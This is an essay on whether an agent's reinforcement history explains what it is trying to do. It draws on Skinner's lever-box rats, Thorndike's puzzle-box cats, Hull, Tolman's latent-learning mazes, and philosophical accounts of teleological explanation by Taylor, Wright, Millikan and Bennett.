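# Whether reinforcement history explains what an agent is trying to do

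## Two questions about one action

A reinforcement history is the record of which of an agent's past actions brought rewards or punishments, and in what circumstances. Psychologists who study learning use such histories to explain the behaviour of animals and people. In everyday life, people more often explain an action by what the agent is trying to achieve, and many philosophers of action do the same. Both explanations can fit the same action, and people have long disagreed about how one bears on the other.

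The usual example is a hungry rat in a box that presses a lever and gets a food pellet. One question is how the rat came to press levers. Earlier presses brought food, and after that it pressed more often. Another question is what the rat is pressing for. The obvious answer is "food", meaning a pellet that it does not have yet. An explanation of how an agent came to act in some way is called an explanation of origin, and an explanation of what a particular action is for is called a purposive explanation. Philosophers also call the second kind teleological, from the Greek word for an end.

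The two questions are easy to confuse in the rat's case, because food is part of both answers, but a human case separates them. Suppose a girl's parents praise her whenever she practises the piano, and she practises more. *Science and Human Behavior* (1953; reissued by the B. F. Skinner Foundation, 2014), by the American psychologist B. F. Skinner, counts approval among the events that strengthen behaviour. Skinner thought that a smile or a "Good" makes whatever came just before it more likely, because people mostly reward the conduct they approve of. Thirty years later the girl, now a woman, is at the piano at eleven at night, playing one slow movement for the sixth time. Her parents' praise is a large part of how she came to be a person who plays, and tonight she is playing to finish a recording. Both explanations are true, and accepting one gives no reason to doubt the other.

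We also can't tell from the praise whether she is playing to make a recording. With the same childhood, she might be playing to prepare a lesson, to calm down, or to please her mother, who is listening in the next room. To find out, we could check whether she stops once she has a clean take and whether she would carry on if she noticed that the microphone was off. A pianist whose parents never praised her could be finishing a recording for the same purpose.

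Someone who puts more trust in history could reply that childhood praise is only a small part of the woman's reinforcement history. A complete record would also include the times she finished a recording and good things came of it, and it might identify the recording as her purpose in playing. So the case shows that one true explanation of origin can leave the purpose open, but not that every such explanation must, however full.

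### What happens in the box

Skinner described his lever box, which psychologists now call a Skinner box, in *The Behavior of Organisms* (1938; reissued by the B. F. Skinner Foundation, 2016). Each rat always had water but could eat freely only once a day, at a fixed time and for a fixed period. After about a week, it reached a similarly high level of hunger just before each feeding, and Skinner ran his experiments at that hour. The box was dark, soundproof and smooth-walled to limit what could set off other behaviour. The rat first waited behind a small door for a minute or two to let the effects of handling wear off.

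Training began with the tray. At first the tray held food, and the rat learned to go to it. Then Skinner kept it empty except when the dispenser, or "magazine", delivered a pellet. The dispenser made a sound as it dropped in each pellet. Typically within ten pellets, the rat went to the tray as soon as it heard the sound, and it seldom went otherwise. Skinner delivered between 50 and 200 pellets this way. During this training, the lever was absent, fixed in place, or connected to nothing.

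On the decisive day, pressing the lever delivered food for the first time. An untrained rat will press a lever a few times an hour, so the experimenter only had to wait. One rat first pressed the lever five minutes after release. It received a pellet, but its behaviour did not visibly change. It pressed again 51½ minutes later, then after another 47½ minutes, then after another 25. After the fourth pellet, the gaps between presses were 43, 21, 28, 10, 10 and 15 seconds, and the rat kept pressing at a nearly constant rate until the food began to reduce its hunger. Skinner tested 78 rats, and this one was the slowest of the 75 that learned. The other three pressed only about once an hour and had not learned within three hours. Twenty rats reached nearly their full rate after a single pellet.

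A pen recorded all this by moving up one step at each press while paper ran beneath it, so a steeper line meant faster pressing. With a few exceptions, Skinner knew only how long each press came after the last. That is enough to establish how food changes the rate of pressing. A large part of the dispute is whether there is some further fact about what each press was for that the pen did not record.

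Skinner counted any movement that pushed the lever down as a press, and he mentioned that a rat might rear up, lose its balance and fall against the lever. The pen moves, the pellet drops, and the fall becomes part of the rat's history of rewarded presses. Nobody would say that the rat fell in order to get food. Such a history can therefore begin with a movement that had no purpose, or at least not the purpose of getting food. Even if the first press was deliberate, food from earlier presses could not have caused it, because there were no earlier presses.

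### The vocabulary of conditioning

Conditioning is the change in behaviour that comes from pairing events with rewards, punishments or other events that matter to the animal. There are two main kinds. Noba's *Conditioning and Learning*, an introductory chapter by the psychologist Mark Bouton, illustrates the first with the Russian physiologist Ivan Pavlov, who rang a bell and then gave a dog food. After enough repetitions, the dog salivated at the bell. This is Pavlovian conditioning, which Skinner called respondent conditioning, and the food comes whatever the dog does. In operant conditioning, the food depends on the animal's own action, such as pressing the lever. Psychologists say that the bell elicits saliva, whereas the rat emits a press, because no particular stimulus forces the rat to press. An operant is a class of actions with a shared effect on the environment, so pressing the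 lever with the left paw, pressing it with the right and falling on it all belong to one operant.

A reinforcer is an event that makes the kind of action it follows more likely in future. The definition does not refer to pleasure or wanting. Skinner (1953) insisted that the only way to tell whether an event is reinforcing for a given animal is to try it and watch how often the animal repeats the action. He did not think it circular to classify events by their effects, but he granted that it would be circular to then say that food strengthens pressing because it is a reinforcer. A reinforcer is positive if presenting it strengthens behaviour, as with food, and negative if removing it does, as with an electric shock. Some reinforcers get their power from others. For example, after the sound of the magazine has preceded food often enough, the sound alone will strengthen pressing.

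People often confuse negative reinforcement with punishment, which is meant to make behaviour less frequent. Noba defines a punisher as a consequence that does make behaviour less frequent. Skinner doubted that this effect lasts, so he preferred to define punishment by its procedure, as presenting something like a shock or withdrawing something like food. He described an experiment in which an animal stopped receiving rewards and was punished for its first responses after that. It responded more slowly for a while, but its rate rose again once the punishment ended, and it eventually made all the responses expected without punishment.

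Extinction is the decline of an action that no longer brings its reinforcer. Skinner's *The Experimental Analysis of Behavior* (American Scientist, 1957) describes producing it by disconnecting the food dispenser. Extinction can take a long time. One pigeon that had been rewarded once every 900 pecks pecked 73,000 times in the first four and a half hours after the rewards stopped. Extinction differs from forgetting, in which behaviour fades because time passes. Pigeons that had not pecked a key for six years still pecked it a good deal when they got the chance.

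Last, a discriminative stimulus signals that an action will now be reinforced. If a trainer feeds a pigeon for stretching its neck while a light is on, and never while it is off, the pigeon comes to stretch mainly when the light is on. The light makes stretching more probable but does not trigger it the way a puff of air triggers a blink.

All these terms leave open what, if anything, the animal is trying to do, and writers who don't dispute its behavior treat that question differently. According to Noba, the rat "recognizes" that presses bring food, and the pellets strengthen its "desire" to act this way. Skinner (1953) called it inaccurate to report even that a pigeon "learns that it will get food by stretching its neck". He would say only that food followed the movement and the movement became more frequent.

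### Three things a history might explain

The claim that an agent's history explains what it does can mean at least three things, and arguments about reinforcement often switch between them.

It can mean that history explains why the agent has a certain goal. A hungry rat does not have to learn to eat, and Skinner attributed food's reinforcing power to evolution. But nobody is born caring about finished recordings, so something in the pianist's life must explain why she does. The sound of the magazine is a harder case. Training has certainly made it a reinforcer, but the definition of a reinforcer does not settle whether training also gave the rat a new goal of producing the sound.

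It can mean that history explains why the agent acts in a certain way. A rat looking for food presses a lever instead of digging in the corner because pressing has produced food in this box. Skinner opened the food tray whenever a pigeon raised its head above a chosen line, and within a minute or two the bird was carrying its head so high that it seldom dropped below the line. The training changed the bird's posture, but it ate grain both before and after.

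Or it can mean that history explains why the agent acted on this occasion. That explanation must also include present conditions. A pigeon perfectly trained to stretch its neck does not do so if it has just eaten, and Skinner distinguished both hunger and signal lights from reinforcement. He also pointed out that a reinforcer cannot strengthen the response it follows, which is already over. It changes the probability of later responses of the same class. In one of his examples, a host calls a dinner guest to the table. Throughout the guest's life, meals have begun with such a call, but he is cross about the long wait, so he asks to wash his hands and stays away as long as he can. Skinner traced this to history too, since the guest must at some time have learned how to annoy people. But we still need the late dinner to explain why he acted on that learning tonight instead of coming when called.

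For the pianist, the three may have different sources. Praise in childhood explains why she plays the piano, the reception of her first album may explain why she wants to make another, and a deadline on Friday explains why she is playing tonight. Someone could know how she came to want a finished recording without knowing that she is acting on that wish now, because she also has it on many evenings when she plays only to relax.

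### Three answers

Asking whether an agent's reinforcement history tells us what its action is for presupposes that the action has a purpose, which is not always so. In *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, Stephen Butterfill (2001) sets out a standard contrast between purposive action and mere response behaviour, which is governed by associations and includes reflexes and learned responses to stimuli. Some lever presses may be mere responses. In those cases, the sight of the lever triggers the press, and food's only role was to build that link. Psychologists can test for such habits. When an action does have a purpose, there are three main views of what reinforcement history contributes.

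One view, whose best-known defender is Skinner, is that saying what a press is for just means saying which consequences have followed such presses in the past. Once we know those consequences, talking about purposes adds nothing. The view is attractive because it relies only on past events, so a future pellet doesn't have to cause the present press. But its defenders have to say which past consequence counts. Each press brought a sound, a pellet, some chewing and a slightly fuller stomach, and we would normally name only one or two of these as what the rat was after.

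On another view, the rat's history explains only where its purpose came from. The purpose of the press depends on what the rat now wants and what it thinks pressing will achieve. Rewards produced that state, but the purpose would be the same if something else had produced it. Philosophers whom Butterfill calls Mentalists hold a closely related position about reasons. In his example, Ashwin buys lilies to cheer up Sarah, who likes them. Mentalists hold that her liking lilies is Ashwin's reason because he acts on the belief that she likes them. Defenders of the view about rats must say what the corresponding state is in a rat, and how anyone could tell that it is there.

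The remaining view, drawn mainly from the philosopher Ruth Millikan, is that history is part of what makes something a goal. In Butterfill's simplified version of her account, Ashwin's purchase has the function of cheering Sarah up because earlier purchases of the same type cheered people up, and because those successes explain why he is buying flowers now. Millikan accepts that beliefs are among the causes of action, so her view differs from Skinner's, though the two can sound alike. In her account, past success determines what the beliefs are about and what the actions they cause are supposed to achieve. Extending the account to goals in general requires explaining new goals, which have no past successes yet.

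Butterfill addresses a narrower question than what an agent's goal is. Both of his camps assume that Ashwin intends to cheer Sarah up, and they disagree about what makes one consideration rather than another his reason for choosing lilies. Butterfill also shows that the camps could agree in each case about which consideration explains an action and still disagree about why it does. If the same is true of purposes, adding examples of rats and pianists will not settle the question unless the views imply different conclusions about at least one example.

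An imaginary case separates these views. Suppose a rat physically identical to the trained rat came into existence a minute ago by accident. If it is put in the box, it will press the lever. If history explains only where a goal came from, this rat is pressing for food, just as the trained rat is. If history is part of what makes something a goal, the new rat is not yet pressing for anything, even though it seems to be. If a purpose is just a record of past consequences, the new rat has no purpose, because it has no such record. People's intuitions about such creatures vary, and some philosophers give those intuitions little weight.

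A single answer may also not fit every agent. Butterfill concludes that each of the camps he describes is right about a different kind of action. People sometimes act because they are aware of a reason as a reason, and in those cases their state of mind determines what the reason was. At other times they act for a purpose without any such awareness, as when someone sees the last bus about to leave and simply runs. He puts the actions of infants, dogs and rats in this second group. If he is right, the pianist and the rat could both be acting for a purpose, but history could play a different role in determining what each purpose was.

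## The Law of Effect and what reward strengthens

In the 1890s, the American psychologist Edward Thorndike shut hungry cats in wooden boxes and timed how long they took to get out. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (2026) counts this work, together with Pavlov's, among the beginnings of modern learning theory. Thorndike explained why the cats got faster over repeated trials with what he called the Law of Effect. On his account, a reward strengthens the connection between a situation and a response, but the animal does not learn about the reward itself. If the same is true of a rat in Skinner's lever box, food explains why the rat presses the lever but is not part of what the rat has learned.

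### Cats in boxes

Thorndike published the experiments in 1898 and reprinted them in *Animal Intelligence* (1911). He put a hungry cat, usually a young one, in a box about 20 inches long and left food in view outside. The cat could open the door with a simple act, such as clawing a wire loop, turning a wooden button or pushing down a lever. He noted how long the cat took to get out, let it eat, and later put it back. If it had not escaped after ten or fifteen minutes, he took it out and did not feed it.

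Most of the cats clawed, bit and squeezed at everything they could reach, sometimes for eight or ten minutes without a break, until a paw happened to catch the loop. Thorndike's cat 12 took 160 seconds to escape from the loop box the first time. Its next five escapes took 30, 90, 60, 15 and 28 seconds. The tenth took 11 seconds, and the last four of its 24 escapes took 8, 6, 6 and 7. The useless scrambling and howling gradually died away. Thorndike thought that the pleasure after a success "stamped in" the successful movement, and that the unsuccessful ones were "stamped out". Improvement was faster in the box with the lever, where a single success almost fixed the act permanently.

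It is hard to tell what these cats were trying to do. Thorndike noticed that they paid little attention to the food and seemed mainly to be struggling against confinement. Two cats, one old and one unusually sluggish, hardly struggled until he had let them out and fed them a few times. After that, they tried to get out whenever he put them in. So one cat may have clawed the loop to get free and another to get fish, and escape times would fall in both cases.

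### What the pleasure stamps in

Thorndike set out to disprove the natural explanation of a trained cat's behavior, which is that the sight of the box reminds the cat of pulling the loop and eating fish, so it pulls the loop again. He attributed this view to the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan, whom he considered the best in the field.

In one test, he compared two ways of returning cats to a box from which they had learned to escape. Three cats had to walk in through the door. Eventually they began going back in by themselves after eating their fish, one on the 18th trial, one on the 26th and one on the 37th. He dropped three other cats in through a hole in the top. They had the same opportunity to connect being in the box with the fish that followed, but after 50, 60 and 75 trials none of them had gone in unprompted. In another test, he pulled the loop with a cat's paw and let the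 cat out to eat. Cats and dogs that had failed to escape on their own did not learn the act this way. Several cats that he guided through one way of working a mechanism later found another, such as turning the button with the nose.

Thorndike inferred that an animal could not learn an act just from an idea of the act and its result. It had to have felt its own impulse to make the movement, and the reward connected that impulse to the sight of the box. But these tests bear more on how a cat learns a movement than on what it expects once it has learned it. A cat that cannot learn from having its paw moved might still claw the loop expecting fish after doing so has worked twenty times.

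Some of his incidental observations are harder to reconcile with Morgan's view. Trained cats clawed at the loop when the door was already open, and they pawed at the place where a loop had been after he removed it. That clawing is hard to describe as a means of opening the door. It looks more like a response triggered by the sight of the box.

Thorndike allowed that animals might have ideas. Every two minutes he clapped four times near the cats' cage and announced, "I must feed those cats." Ten seconds later, he got up and brought a piece of fish, which a cat had to climb the netting to reach. After between 30 and 60 trials, a cat would climb before he had moved. He thought the signal probably reminded it of what he was about to do, although he could not rule out a direct link between the signal and climbing. An older cat responded much less reliably, and dogs given a similar test mostly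 failed to anticipate the food. He accepted that a trained act might have an "aura of memories" around it, but left open whether the memories helped cause the act, since a direct bond between situation and impulse might be enough.

By 1911, Thorndike had turned the idea into a general law. He stated that when an animal makes several responses in the same situation, the ones closely followed by satisfaction become more firmly connected with that situation and are more likely to happen again when it recurs. Discomfort weakens the connection, and more satisfaction or discomfort produces a larger change. He also proposed the Law of Exercise, which holds that repetition alone strengthens a connection. He argued that these two laws together account for all learning.

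In Thorndike's theory, the later a reward follows an action, the less it strengthens that action. He imagined four boxes whose doors open one, five, fifty and five hundred seconds after a cat turns a button. The cat would learn fastest with the shortest delay and almost certainly never with the longest. He also thought a cat learned less when it turned the button by accident while clawing elsewhere, because it was not attending to the movement that worked.

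Thorndike explicitly rejected the doctrine that needing a result helps to produce the act that achieves it. A difficulty triggers whatever responses the animal's nature and past have attached to it, and relief "acts only as a premium to the connection" that produced it. For the rat, the situation is the box with its lever, the response is a press, and the food is the premium. Once the connection is strong, the sight of the lever brings on a press. On this stimulus-response account, food influences later presses only through the connection it has already strengthened.

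### How Hull and Skinner changed the Law

Clark Hull, whose theory dominated American research on learning in the 1940s, kept Thorndike's connection but tried to replace "satisfaction" with something more physical. In *Principles of Behavior* (1943), he proposed that a response becomes more strongly attached to a stimulus when a drive, such as hunger, is reduced soon after the response. *Edward Chace Tolman e o uso da aprendizagem latente e do reforçamento* (Santana and Borba, 2015) quotes Edward Tolman, Hull's great opponent, as explaining that a hungry rat in a maze relieves its hunger sooner by taking the true path than by entering a blind alley, and that this relief supposedly strengthens the connections the rat has just used.

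Hull also separated how well an animal has learned a response from how strongly it tends to make the response now. He calculated the present tendency by multiplying habit strength by drive strength. A well-trained rat that has just eaten has a strong habit but hardly any drive, so it presses very little. This let Hull explain why a full rat stops pressing without supposing that it had been pressing for food and no longer wants any. In his theory, hunger strengthens the tendency to press but does not direct it toward a goal. Hunger also produces internal sensations, which can become part of the situation that triggers the response.

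Skinner gave up the connection as an explanation. In American Scientist, he discussed the Dutch physiologist Rudolf Magnus, who had tried to explain by reflexes every posture of a cat hunting a mouse, leaving only the cat's decision to go after the mouse. Skinner pointed out that nobody had fully explained that decision as a reflex, even using Pavlov's work. He proposed measuring how likely an action was and finding which conditions changed that likelihood. For example, Norman Guttman and his colleagues at Duke University trained pigeons to peck a key lit by light with a wavelength of 550 nanometres, then tested them on other colours without further rewards. The birds pecked fastest at the original colour, and a shift of only 10 nanometres slowed them considerably. A follower of Thorndike might say that a bond had spread to similar situations, but Skinner was content with the measured relation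 between colour and pecking and posited no bond.

Introductory textbooks often miss this difference. Robert Jensen reviewed 48 of them in *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps* (2006) and found persistent errors, including the description of Skinner as a stimulus-response psychologist.

Skinner also counted actions by their shared effect, not by the movements involved, and Tolman agreed with him on this point. Tolman thought the responses that matter to psychology are changes an animal makes in its relation to its surroundings, whichever muscles it uses. Neither way of counting shows what the animal is trying to achieve. Anything the animal does that lowers the lever counts as a press, even an accidental fall. Skinner explained purpose separately, in terms of past consequences, and his way of counting does not by itself establish that explanation.

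### Five presses in numbers

A simple rule makes it easier to see what a theory of strengthening contains. Let S be the strength of the rat's tendency to press, and M the highest value that S can reach. After each rewarded press, S rises by a fixed fraction, a, of the distance it still has to go:

change in S = a × (M − S)

Robert Bush and Frederick Mosteller built mathematical models of learning on rules of this kind in the early 1950s, and Hull's curve for habit growth has the same shape. Suppose that S starts at 0, the ceiling is 1 and the fraction is 0.2. The first rewarded press raises S from 0 to 0.2. The remaining distance is 0.8, and a fifth of that is 0.16, so the second press raises S to 0.36. The third raises it to about 0.49, the fourth to 0.59 and the fifth to 0.67. After n rewarded presses, S = 1 − 0.8ⁿ. The early presses add most, and S approaches the ceiling without reaching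 it. The model can represent extinction by setting the ceiling to 0 for unrewarded presses. One press without food then lowers S from 0.67 to 0.54.

Individual animals fit the rule less well. The fraction would have to be close to 1 for Skinner's quickest rats, which needed only one pellet, and no fixed fraction produces the sudden jump of his slowest learner if the rate of pressing follows S. The rule could still hold if it describes the average over many animals, or if a tendency has to pass some threshold before it shows in behavior.

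No term in the rule represents the purpose of the press. Food only determines whether S goes up. If water or warmth raised S by the same fraction towards the same ceiling, five rewarded presses would again give 0.67, and nobody could tell from that number alone which reward the rat had received, let alone which it was now seeking. A modeller could let larger rewards raise the ceiling, but that would only capture the size of the reward, not what it was.

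The rat could still have a purpose, because a rule with no term for purpose might describe the animal incompletely. But the rule implies that a press depends on the stored strength and the present situation, so making food unwanted while the rat is away from the lever should leave S at 0.67. Later experimenters tested this prediction by outcome devaluation.

### Is the Law circular?

Suppose we say that the rat presses more often because a reinforcer, the pellet, followed its presses. If our only evidence that the pellet is a reinforcer is that the rat now presses more often, we are saying only that pressing increased because something happened that increases pressing. Skinner, as we saw, declined to explain pressing this way, but critics doubted that the Law of Effect amounted to anything more.

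Thorndike had tried to define his terms independently of learning. He called a state of affairs satisfying if the animal "does nothing to avoid" it and often acts to attain and preserve it. We can watch whether a cat stays with the fish and keeps eating before we ask whether rewarding it with fish will teach it to claw a loop. This makes the Law less circular, but the definition describes the animal as acting to attain something, which is close to stating the action's purpose. A defender of the Law who wants to avoid appealing to purposes would have to show that the definition works without describing the animal this way.

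The best-known reply to the charge came from the American psychologist Paul Meehl in *On the Circularity of the Law of Effect* (1950). Meehl allowed that we first identify a reinforcer by its effect on one response, but we can then predict that it will strengthen others. If pellets make a rat press a lever more, they should also make it pull a chain more, or turn left more often in a maze. That prediction goes beyond the original observation and could turn out false, so the Law has content. Meehl called an event that strengthens any response the animal can learn a "trans-situational" reinforcer. He distinguished a weak law, that all reinforcers are trans-situational, from a strong law, that no response gains strength without one.

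Results from one of Thorndike's own boxes may be a problem for the weak law. He opened the box whenever the cat licked itself or, in other trials, scratched itself. Escape and fish did make the cats lick and scratch, but learning took unusually long for such easy acts. With practice, the lick also shrank to a quick turn of the head and a dab or two of the tongue. If the door then stayed shut, the cat did not immediately try again, whereas a cat that had pushed a latch would have. Thorndike did not know why. Evidently, the same rewards work better on some acts than on others. Meehl's reply still holds, because the weak law makes a prediction even if that prediction partly fails, but the law needs qualifying.

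Matthias Borgstede (2021), in *Why Do Individuals Seek Information?*, supplies another way to identify reinforcers, although his own aim was to explain why animals appear to seek information. He treats a reinforcer as something that statistically predicts evolutionary fitness, meaning an individual's contribution to the future population. His version of the Law is

w × Δb = β × Cov(p, b) + δ

Here Δb is the change in the time an animal spends on an activity, such as pressing a lever, and w is the animal's fitness. Cov(p, b) measures how much pressing and food vary together across batches of trials. If food arrives equally often whatever the rat does, this term is zero and reinforcement has no effect. β measures how strongly food predicts fitness, and δ covers all other influences on behaviour. In principle, a biologist could avoid the circularity by estimating β without checking whether food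 makes rats press levers.

Thorndike considered a rougher version of this idea, that what satisfies animals is what is good for them, and doubted it. Food, company and sleep fit the pattern, but he pointed out that people also find overeating and alcohol very satisfying. Borgstede could reply that a statistical predictor of fitness can be right on the whole and still be wrong about alcohol. Still, a link to fitness explains why evolution might have made food an effective reinforcer, and a rat can press a lever to get food without trying to produce descendants.

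Meehl's test comes closer to showing what the rat wants. If food will strengthen nearly anything a rat can do, the rat may want food in general. That doesn't establish why it pressed the lever this time, because the sight of the lever might simply have triggered the press.

### Rats that learned without being fed

Tolman thought that Thorndike had misunderstood how reward operates. *Edward Chace Tolman* (Ritchie, 1964) reprints the autobiographical sketch in which Tolman made this complaint. He wrote that, on Thorndike's theory, an animal learns because some irrelevant pleasantness hits it after it acts, "as from a squirt gun", and not because its actions achieved a goal it wanted. He could not see how a pleasure that was already over could select the right connections in the brain merely because they were the last ones used.

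This argument is weaker than it sounds. Thorndike had suggested that nerve cells keep connections that favour their own life processes and loosen the others. Those connections still exist when the food arrives, so the food can affect them without acting on the past. Tolman's better argument came from maze experiments.

In 1930, Tolman and his student Charles Honzik ran hungry rats through a maze with 14 choice points, once a day for 17 days, and counted how often each rat entered a blind alley. One group found food at the end every day, and its errors fell steadily from about ten a run to about three. Another group never found food in the maze, and its errors fell a little before levelling off at six or seven. A third group first found food at the end of the run on day 11. Until then, these rats had done about as badly as the rats that never found any, and they made around seven errors on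 day 11. On day 12, they made two or three, no more than the rats that had found food there from the start.

The rule with the fraction of 0.2 shows why this result was awkward for the Law. By the morning of day 12, the rats that had always found food had eaten in the maze eleven times, so the strength of their correct turns should have been about 0.91. The late-fed rats had eaten there once. If only food strengthens a turn, the strength of their correct turns should have been 0.2, and they should have kept making many more errors for days. Psychologists call what the late-fed rats had acquired latent learning, because it did not show until the rats had something to gain from it.

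Tolman concluded that the rats had been learning the layout of the maze all along, without reward, and that food gave them a reason to use what they knew. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (2013), by the neuroscientists Ray Dolan and Peter Dayan, contrasts Tolman's cognitive map with the rival stimulus-response view, in which the brain resembles a telephone switchboard that connects incoming signals to outgoing movements. Santana and Borba quote Tolman as saying that the brain turns incoming signals into a tentative map of routes and relations, and that this map finally determines what the animal does.

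In Tolman's theory, the unit of learning was an expectation. He discussed a rodent that learns to pull a string with food tied to the far end. In a stimulus-response account, the string comes to trigger pulling. In Tolman's account, after enough pulls have brought the food within reach, the animal expects that pulling the string will bring food. The food is therefore part of what the animal has learned, whereas Thorndike's bond leaves it out.

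*Place vs. Response Learning* lists what Tolman and his colleagues thought a rat might have learned if it reliably finds food in a simple maze: to follow paths with certain marks, to turn right at the junction, or to head for the spot under the window. They set the marks aside because Honzik had found that rats make poor use of them. An experimenter can separate turning from heading for a place by starting the rat from the opposite side of a cross-shaped maze, where a right turn leads away from the window. Laboratories got conflicting results, and it now seems that rats can learn either.

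The 1930 experiment does not prove that reward is unnecessary for learning. Jensen counts that claim among the textbook errors too, along with the claim that no behavioural theory could explain the results. The rats that never found food still improved somewhat, so something may have been rewarding them, possibly being lifted out of the maze when they reached the end. Later learning also depends on what an animal does before it is rewarded. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* (2026) describes an experiment in which Karn and Munn prepared groups of rats differently before introducing food. Some only got used to confinement, while others explored the maze until they reached the empty place where food would later be. Differences like these had a significant effect on later learning. Tolman and Honzik's rats had also ended each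 run at the future feeding place.

But weak rewards during the first ten days can explain only why the late-fed rats had learned something, not why they began to use it so suddenly. If the links had been growing stronger all that time, the rats should have been making fewer errors by day 10.

### Hull's reply

Hull already had a mechanism that could account for a sudden change. In the early 1930s, he had proposed that parts of eating, such as salivating and small chewing movements, can occur before there is any food. He called them anticipatory goal responses. When a rat eats at the end of a maze, these responses become attached to the sights and smells there, and later, similar sights and smells begin to trigger them earlier in the run. The responses also produce sensations in the rat's mouth and throat, which can themselves act as stimuli for running and turning.

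On this account, small rewards, such as getting out of the maze, linked each junction to the correct turn during the late-fed rats' first ten days. Without the prospect of food, the rats had little incentive to run, so these links hardly showed in their behavior. On day 11, they ate at the end of the maze, and parts of the eating response, such as slight chewing and salivating, became attached to that place. On day 12, features of the alleys that resembled the end set off these responses, which made the rats run more vigorously and take the turns they had already learned. In *A Behavior System* (1952), Hull changed his theory so that the size of a reward affected this incentive, which can change overnight, rather than the strength of the habit, which grows slowly.

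This reply is ingenious, and it uses only the terms of stimulus and response. But it requires one meal in the last compartment to change what a rat does at junctions a long way back, and to favour the correct turn there over the blind alley, even though both look much like the rest of the maze.

More importantly, Hull's reply abandons the simplest version of the Law. He conceded that what an animal has learned can differ from what it currently does, so its responses are not a record of its learning. He also conceded that strengthened links do not explain the run on day 12 unless we add something happening inside the rat during the run that depends on the food at the end. Tolman called this an expectation. Hull described it as a faint rehearsal of eating, which past meals had produced and which would fade if the food stopped coming. He thought a physical response of this kind could play the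 role of an expectation without being mysterious, and he and Tolman may have been partly describing the same thing. In Hull's revised theory, something must stand in for the food each time the rat runs, whereas Thorndike could leave the food out of the explanation once it had strengthened the link.

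## What it means to explain an action by its goal

Hull and Tolman both eventually proposed that something inside the rat stands in for food while the rat is still running. This does not show that the rat runs in order to eat, because a faint rehearsal of eating could be another stimulus that triggers running. To decide whether the rat runs in order to eat, we would need a definition of "in order to", and philosophers and scientists have offered several since the 1940s.

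These definitions are hard to apply in four kinds of case. An agent may never reach its goal, like a rat pressing a lever that an experimenter has disconnected. Its goal may not exist, as when a chemist spends years looking for a nonexistent element. An accident may bring about what the agent would have wanted, as when a hungry rat falls against a lever that delivers food. And a thermostat keeps a room at a steady temperature, although few people think it is trying to do anything. Most of us would agree that the chemist has a goal, that the rat pressing the disconnected lever may well have one, and that the fall has none, but opinions about the thermostat differ.

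### What the situation requires

The philosopher Charles Taylor defended purposive explanation against the behaviourists in *The Explanation of Behaviour* (1964). Ayers (1984), in *Psychological Behaviorism, Explanation and Action*, quotes his definition. A goal G explains a behaviour B if B occurs because the situation just before it "required B for G to come about". Taylor added that, with people and animals, the situation must require B in the agent's own view.

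For the rat, the goal G is getting a pellet, the situation S is a closed box in which only the lever delivers pellets, and the behavior B is pressing the lever. If Taylor's definition fits, the rat presses the lever because, as far as it can tell, it must do so to get a pellet. If it had to pull a chain instead, it would pull the chain once it had found that out. This is close to the doctrine Thorndike rejected, that needing a result helps to produce the act that achieves it.

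Taylor counted such explanations as causal, since they cite something that holds before the behaviour and brings it about, and he thought we could test them in the ordinary way. They differ from what he called mechanistic explanations because they rely on a law that refers to a goal. On his definition, someone who ascribes a purpose to the rat is claiming that its presses depend on what the situation requires for getting food, and we can check this by changing what the situation requires. In Taylor's view, behaviourists wrongly assumed that a purpose could explain a press only by being a further event that pushes the rat's body, alongside the events we can see. Since nobody observes any such event, they concluded that science could ignore purposes.

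A goal may explain only part of what an agent does. Ayers imagines reaching into a basket that holds an apple, an orange and a banana, and taking the apple. Wanting something to eat explains taking a piece of fruit but not choosing the apple. Similarly, wanting food may explain why the rat presses the lever but not why it uses its left paw.

D. W. Hamlyn, another critic of behaviourism whom Ayers discusses, asked why a rat would go on pressing if it did not see that pressing produces what it wants. Hamlyn seems to have thought the question had no good answer, but Thorndike had one: the sight of the lever sets off the pressing. We need experiments, not a definition of purpose, to find out whether that is true of a particular rat.

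### Because it tends to work

The American philosopher Larry Wright reworked Taylor's definition in a paper of 1972 and a book of 1976. Trusted (1987), in *Teleological Explanations*, gives the version in the book, where S now stands for the agent. S does B for the sake of G if and only if:

(i) B tends to bring about G, and

(ii) B occurs because it tends to bring about G.

The second clause excludes useful accidents. When the rat loses its balance and lands on a live lever, the fall tends to bring food. But the rat falls because it loses its balance, not because falling there brings food, so it does not fall for the sake of food.

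Suppose the pellet from this accident makes the rat press again, and more pellets keep it pressing. The later presses seem to occur because presses bring food. Ruth Millikan argued that this can only mean they occur because *past* presses brought food, since a fact about the present press could hardly cause that press. Koons, in *Teleology as Higher-Order Causation*, reports that Wright rejected this amendment, and agrees with Wright. Koons argues that "presses tend to bring food" is a general truth, not a fact about the present press, and that general truths can help explain particular events.

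I would be hard to overstate how much turns on this for the rat.

Philosophers have disagreed about whether Skinner's operants satisfy Wright's formula. On Millikan's reading, clause (ii) comes close to summarising a reinforcement history. On Wright's own reading, past pellets are only one way that the tendency of lever presses to bring food can influence the animal. Millikan is right that the tendency must influence the animal somehow. If an experimenter cuts the lever's wire overnight, presses no longer tend to bring food, but this makes no difference to the rat until something informs it. But the influence need not depend on past rewards for pressing, because a person could learn what the lever does by reading the instructions on the box.

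Wright's formula also applies to things that have no goals. Koons gives the example of ice that keeps a crevice in a rock open. The ice is there because it keeps the crevice open, so it meets both conditions. Andrew Woodfield proposed adding that the result must be good for the thing in question, which excludes the ice because nothing is good for ice. This condition suits the functions of organs better than it suits goals, since people pursue many things that are bad for them.

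The formula also leaves out impossible goals. People spent centuries trying to square the circle with ruler and compass, but no such construction tends to square it, because the task is impossible. *Wright on Teleological Descriptions of Goal-Directed Behavior* (Nissen, 1983) includes impossible goals among several objections to Wright. Wright could answer the case of the disconnected lever by saying that presses in boxes of this kind generally bring food, even if these presses don't, but he has no similar answer for the circle.

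### What the animal registers

Jonathan Bennett, who also built on Taylor, replaced the actual tendency with the animal's information about it. His *Cognitive ethology* (1983) starts by calling an animal A/G when its position and build mean that doing A will soon get it G. A hungry rat beside a working lever is pressing/eating, and a cat below a nest full of chicks is climbing/eating. As a first attempt, Bennett says that G is an animal's goal if, for any A it can physically do, the animal does A whenever it is A/G.

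No animal does A whenever it is A/G, that is, whenever doing A would bring about G. Bennett offered to prove this for any animal and any goal by supplying the goal only if the animal lay down and stood up three times in quick succession. The animal wouldn't do it unless he somehow informed it of the arrangement. Skinner had in effect already run this test. From the moment he connected the lever, pressing it would have brought his slowest learner food, but the animal took more than two hours to start pressing steadily. So Bennett changed the condition to say that the animal does A whenever it *registers* that it is A/G. Registering is his term for having information in a way that may fall short of full belief.

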